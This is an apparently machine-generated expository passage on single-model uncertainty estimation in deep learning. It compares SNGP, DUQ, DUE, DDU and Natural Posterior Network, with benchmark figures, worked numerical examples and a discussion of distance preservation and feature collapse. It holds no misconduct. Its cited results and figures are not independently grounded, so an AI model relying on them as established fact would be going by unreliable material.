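5. For a new input, compute the mean logits and their variance φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), and average the softmax over the resulting Gaussian.

Because of the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in step 4, each confidently classified example barely reduces the variance. A hundred nearly identical images, each with p = 0.99, lower it only from 1 to 0.50, whereas a hundred regression observations with noise variance 1 would lower it to 0.01.

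The variance also has little effect on confidence in this version. It can't exceed about 1, so the formula m/√(1 + πv/8) reduces a two-class logit by at most 15%. With a mean logit of 5, confidence falls only from 99.3% to 98.6%. Most of the reduction in confidence must come from the mean logit returning to zero as the features move away from the training data. A later version in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) tunes the prior variance on held-out data, so the variance can have a larger effect.

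In two-dimensional tests with 500 points per class, SNGP's uncertainty resembled that of an exact Gaussian process. An ensemble and dropout were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. With the Gaussian-process layer but no spectral normalisation, the same network's uncertainty still depended strongly on that boundary.

SNGP also suffers from variance starvation because its features are fixed. Van Amersfoort and colleagues fitted it to one-dimensional regression data with a gap in the middle. Its error bars in the gap were wide with 1,000 observations, but with a million they were as narrow as the error bars where there was data.

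### DUQ and deep kernel learning

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method from van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 paper, has no Gaussian process. It keeps one centroid eₖ for each class, a running average of that class's transformed features, and scores an input by

Kₖ(x) = exp(−‖Wₖh(x) − eₖ‖²/2nσ²)

where Wₖ is a learned matrix, n the length of the centroid and σ a length-scale. The class with the highest score wins. Because the scores need not add up to 1, they can all be near zero, which signals that no class fits.

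To prevent collapse, DUQ penalises the squared length of the gradient of Σₖ Kₖ with respect to the input whenever it differs from 1. This discourages both too much sensitivity and too little. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' tests on two interlocking crescents, penalising only excess sensitivity gave clearly worse uncertainty estimates. But a gradient has only one direction at each input, so the function can satisfy the penalty by responding to x₁ while ignoring x₂. For this reason, they call their explanation of the penalty's success speculative. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty with a network built to guarantee upper and lower bounds on sensitivity.

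The penalty can also make training difficult. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a ResNet-50 did not train to reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced the penalty.

In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues returned to deep kernel learning with DUE, a method that combines a spectrally normalised residual network with a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process summarises the data with a few learned pseudo-inputs, called inducing points. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10. This approximation keeps the original kernel, so DUE's error bars in the gap stayed wide even with a million observations.

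DUE also did well on a medical regression benchmark based on an infant health programme, in which a model predicts the effect of treatment and refers the most uncertain cases to an expert. Referring the most uncertain 10% of cases, rather than a random 10%, reduced the error from 0.91 to 0.48 for DUE and from 1.14 to 0.76 for an ensemble of five networks, so DUE's uncertainty better identified the cases it would get wrong.

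### Comparisons with ensembles and feature density

The original SNGP paper reported better detection than an ensemble of ten networks. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, SNGP's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.990 on house numbers and 0.905 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.964 and 0.888 for the ensemble. SNGP took 6 milliseconds per image, and the ensemble took 38.

Later measurements were less favourable. The table gives AUROC for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. In 2022, Liu and colleagues used softmax confidence as the score and ensembles of ten members. Van Amersfoort and colleagues mostly used the entropy of the prediction, and their ensembles had five members.

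| Method | House numbers, Liu | CIFAR-100, Liu | House numbers, van Amersfoort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.932 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.945 | 0.894 | – |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 0.964 | 0.902 | – |
| SNGP | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.940 |
| DUQ | – | – | 0.940 |
| DUE | – | – | 0.958 |
| Ensemble | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.967 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 0.967 | 0.920 | – |

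In Liu and colleagues' results, the whole gain over an ordinary network came from the Gaussian-process layer. Spectral normalisation, which is meant to prevent collapse, made no difference. The ensemble was better than SNGP on CIFAR-100, where the unfamiliar images resemble the training data, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found the ensemble better on house numbers too. Scoring by the size of the logits raised SNGP's AUROC on house numbers to 0.984.

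The evidence that distance constraints matter is stronger for text than for images. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer for language, to recognise requests for 150 services and tested it on requests outside them. The AUROC was 0.897 for the ordinary network, 0.941 with the Gaussian-process layer alone, 0.969 for SNGP and 0.964 for an ensemble. One of the most striking results for images comes from the 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, where the AUROC of a deep kernel method rose from 0.498, about chance, to 0.959 with distance constraints. That result is confounded because the architecture also changed, from a VGG network to a Wide ResNet.

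The Gaussian-process layer also improved calibration under mild shifts. On CIFAR-100 images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 26% for the ordinary network, 15% for the ensemble and 6% for SNGP, with or without spectral normalisation. Some of this gain may come from tuning the prior variance on held-out data, which rescales the logits much as temperature scaling does.

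Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) is a simpler alternative that doesn't use a Gaussian process. It trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation, fits one Gaussian to each class's features and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports DDU detection scores of 89.6 on house numbers and 92.1 on photographs of scenes, compared with 82.9 and 86.5 for an ensemble. DUQ with spectral normalisation averaged 88.7 and 90.8 but varied much more between runs. These figures suggest that much of the benefit comes from measuring distance in feature space, which doesn't require a stationary prior.

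The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still credits SNGP with matching an ensemble's detection while using nearly as little compute as a single network, but notes that SNGP has only one feature map and so misses the uncertainty between different solutions that training could have found. The benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues tests the distance constraints more directly. In it, a version of SNGP tracked the true error of the predictions much better than deep kernel learning did. Adding spectral normalisation to ensembles and dropout preserved distances better but did not improve their epistemic uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between networks and need not depend on distance.

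The image and text results above come from ResNets and BERT, which date from 2018 or earlier. These results do not show that a stationary output layer would beat an ensemble or a simple density score on a current model.

### Which distance to preserve

Researchers put Gaussian processes on learned features because the distance between two raw images is a poor measure of their similarity. Features that preserve input distances may therefore have the same problem. Brightening every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.2 moves it 5.6 units, while changing ten pixels from black to white, which might turn a 3 into an 8, moves it 3.2. A network that preserved pixel distances exactly would treat the brighter 3 as the less familiar image.

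van Amersfoort and colleagues raised a version of this objection to their own method. If x₂ in their example is a medical measurement, a value of 1,000 should cause alarm. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it, and forcing it to respond may reduce accuracy. The training data can't distinguish these cases. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the difficulty in its definitions, where two inputs are a positive distance apart only if they differ in meaning. But spectral normalisation acts on the numbers that enter the network, and has no access to such a distance.

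Liu and colleagues reply that bounds on the surface distance still imply looser bounds on the distance in meaning, as long as the two distances differ by at most a finite factor. This is true but weak, because the factor can be enormous. For example, adding "not" to a sentence changes one word but reverses its meaning. Their stronger argument is that the method worked on text, where surface distance seems especially uninformative.

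Their experiments with data augmentation support a different remedy. Training on altered images that keep their labels teaches the network which changes to ignore. With the Gaussian-process layer, augmentation raised a CIFAR-10 network's AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images from 0.964 to 0.978 on house numbers and from 0.902 to 0.927 on CIFAR-100. Adding spectral normalisation brought no further gain. In these experiments, using the modeller's knowledge of which changes matter helped more than bounding all changes uniformly.

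### Density models on ReLU features

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, obtain reversion to a default prediction from a probability density on the features instead of a stationary kernel. Their network, NatPN, gives each input an amount of evidence n(x) = N·p(h(x)), where p is the density fitted to the training features and N is a fixed budget. For a classifier, the final probabilities are

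(n₀π₀ + n(x)π(x))/(n₀ + n(x))

where π(x) is the network's own prediction, π₀ the default and n₀ the weight of the default. Because a density integrates to 1, raising it at the training features forces it down elsewhere.

Suppose there are two classes, with π₀ = 50% and n₀ = 1, and the network predicts one class with 99.99% probability. If the evidence is 1,000·exp(−r²/2) at distance r from the centre of the training features, the final confidence is 99.9% at r = 0, 96% at r = 3 and 50.2% at r = 5.

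Charpentier and colleagues prove that for a ReLU network, the evidence falls to zero along almost every ray from the origin. As in the proof by Hein and colleagues, the features along a ray eventually take the form αVx + a, so they grow without bound unless Vx is zero. A density with bounded derivatives must vanish as its argument goes to infinity, because the bound rules out ever-narrower spikes. The linear growth that pushes a softmax towards certainty therefore pushes NatPN towards its default. The theorem assumes that the rows of V are linearly independent, but this argument needs only one non-zero row.

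An exact Gaussian process with an RBF kernel on the same features would also revert to its prior along these rays. Neither model's features need to preserve distances in this limit. Reversion is no longer guaranteed for either model if layer normalisation keeps the features bounded.

The default can encode domain knowledge. *PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) extends NatPN to predict how altering a gene changes a cell's gene expression, and its default is the unaltered cell. A prediction of little change can then mean either that the gene has little effect or that the training data contained nothing like it, and the evidence distinguishes the two.

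The theorem does not rule out feature collapse. With h(x) = x₁, raising x₂ alone from 0 to 1,000 leaves the features, and therefore the evidence, unchanged. Scaling up the whole input (1, 1000) lowers the evidence because x₁ grows too.
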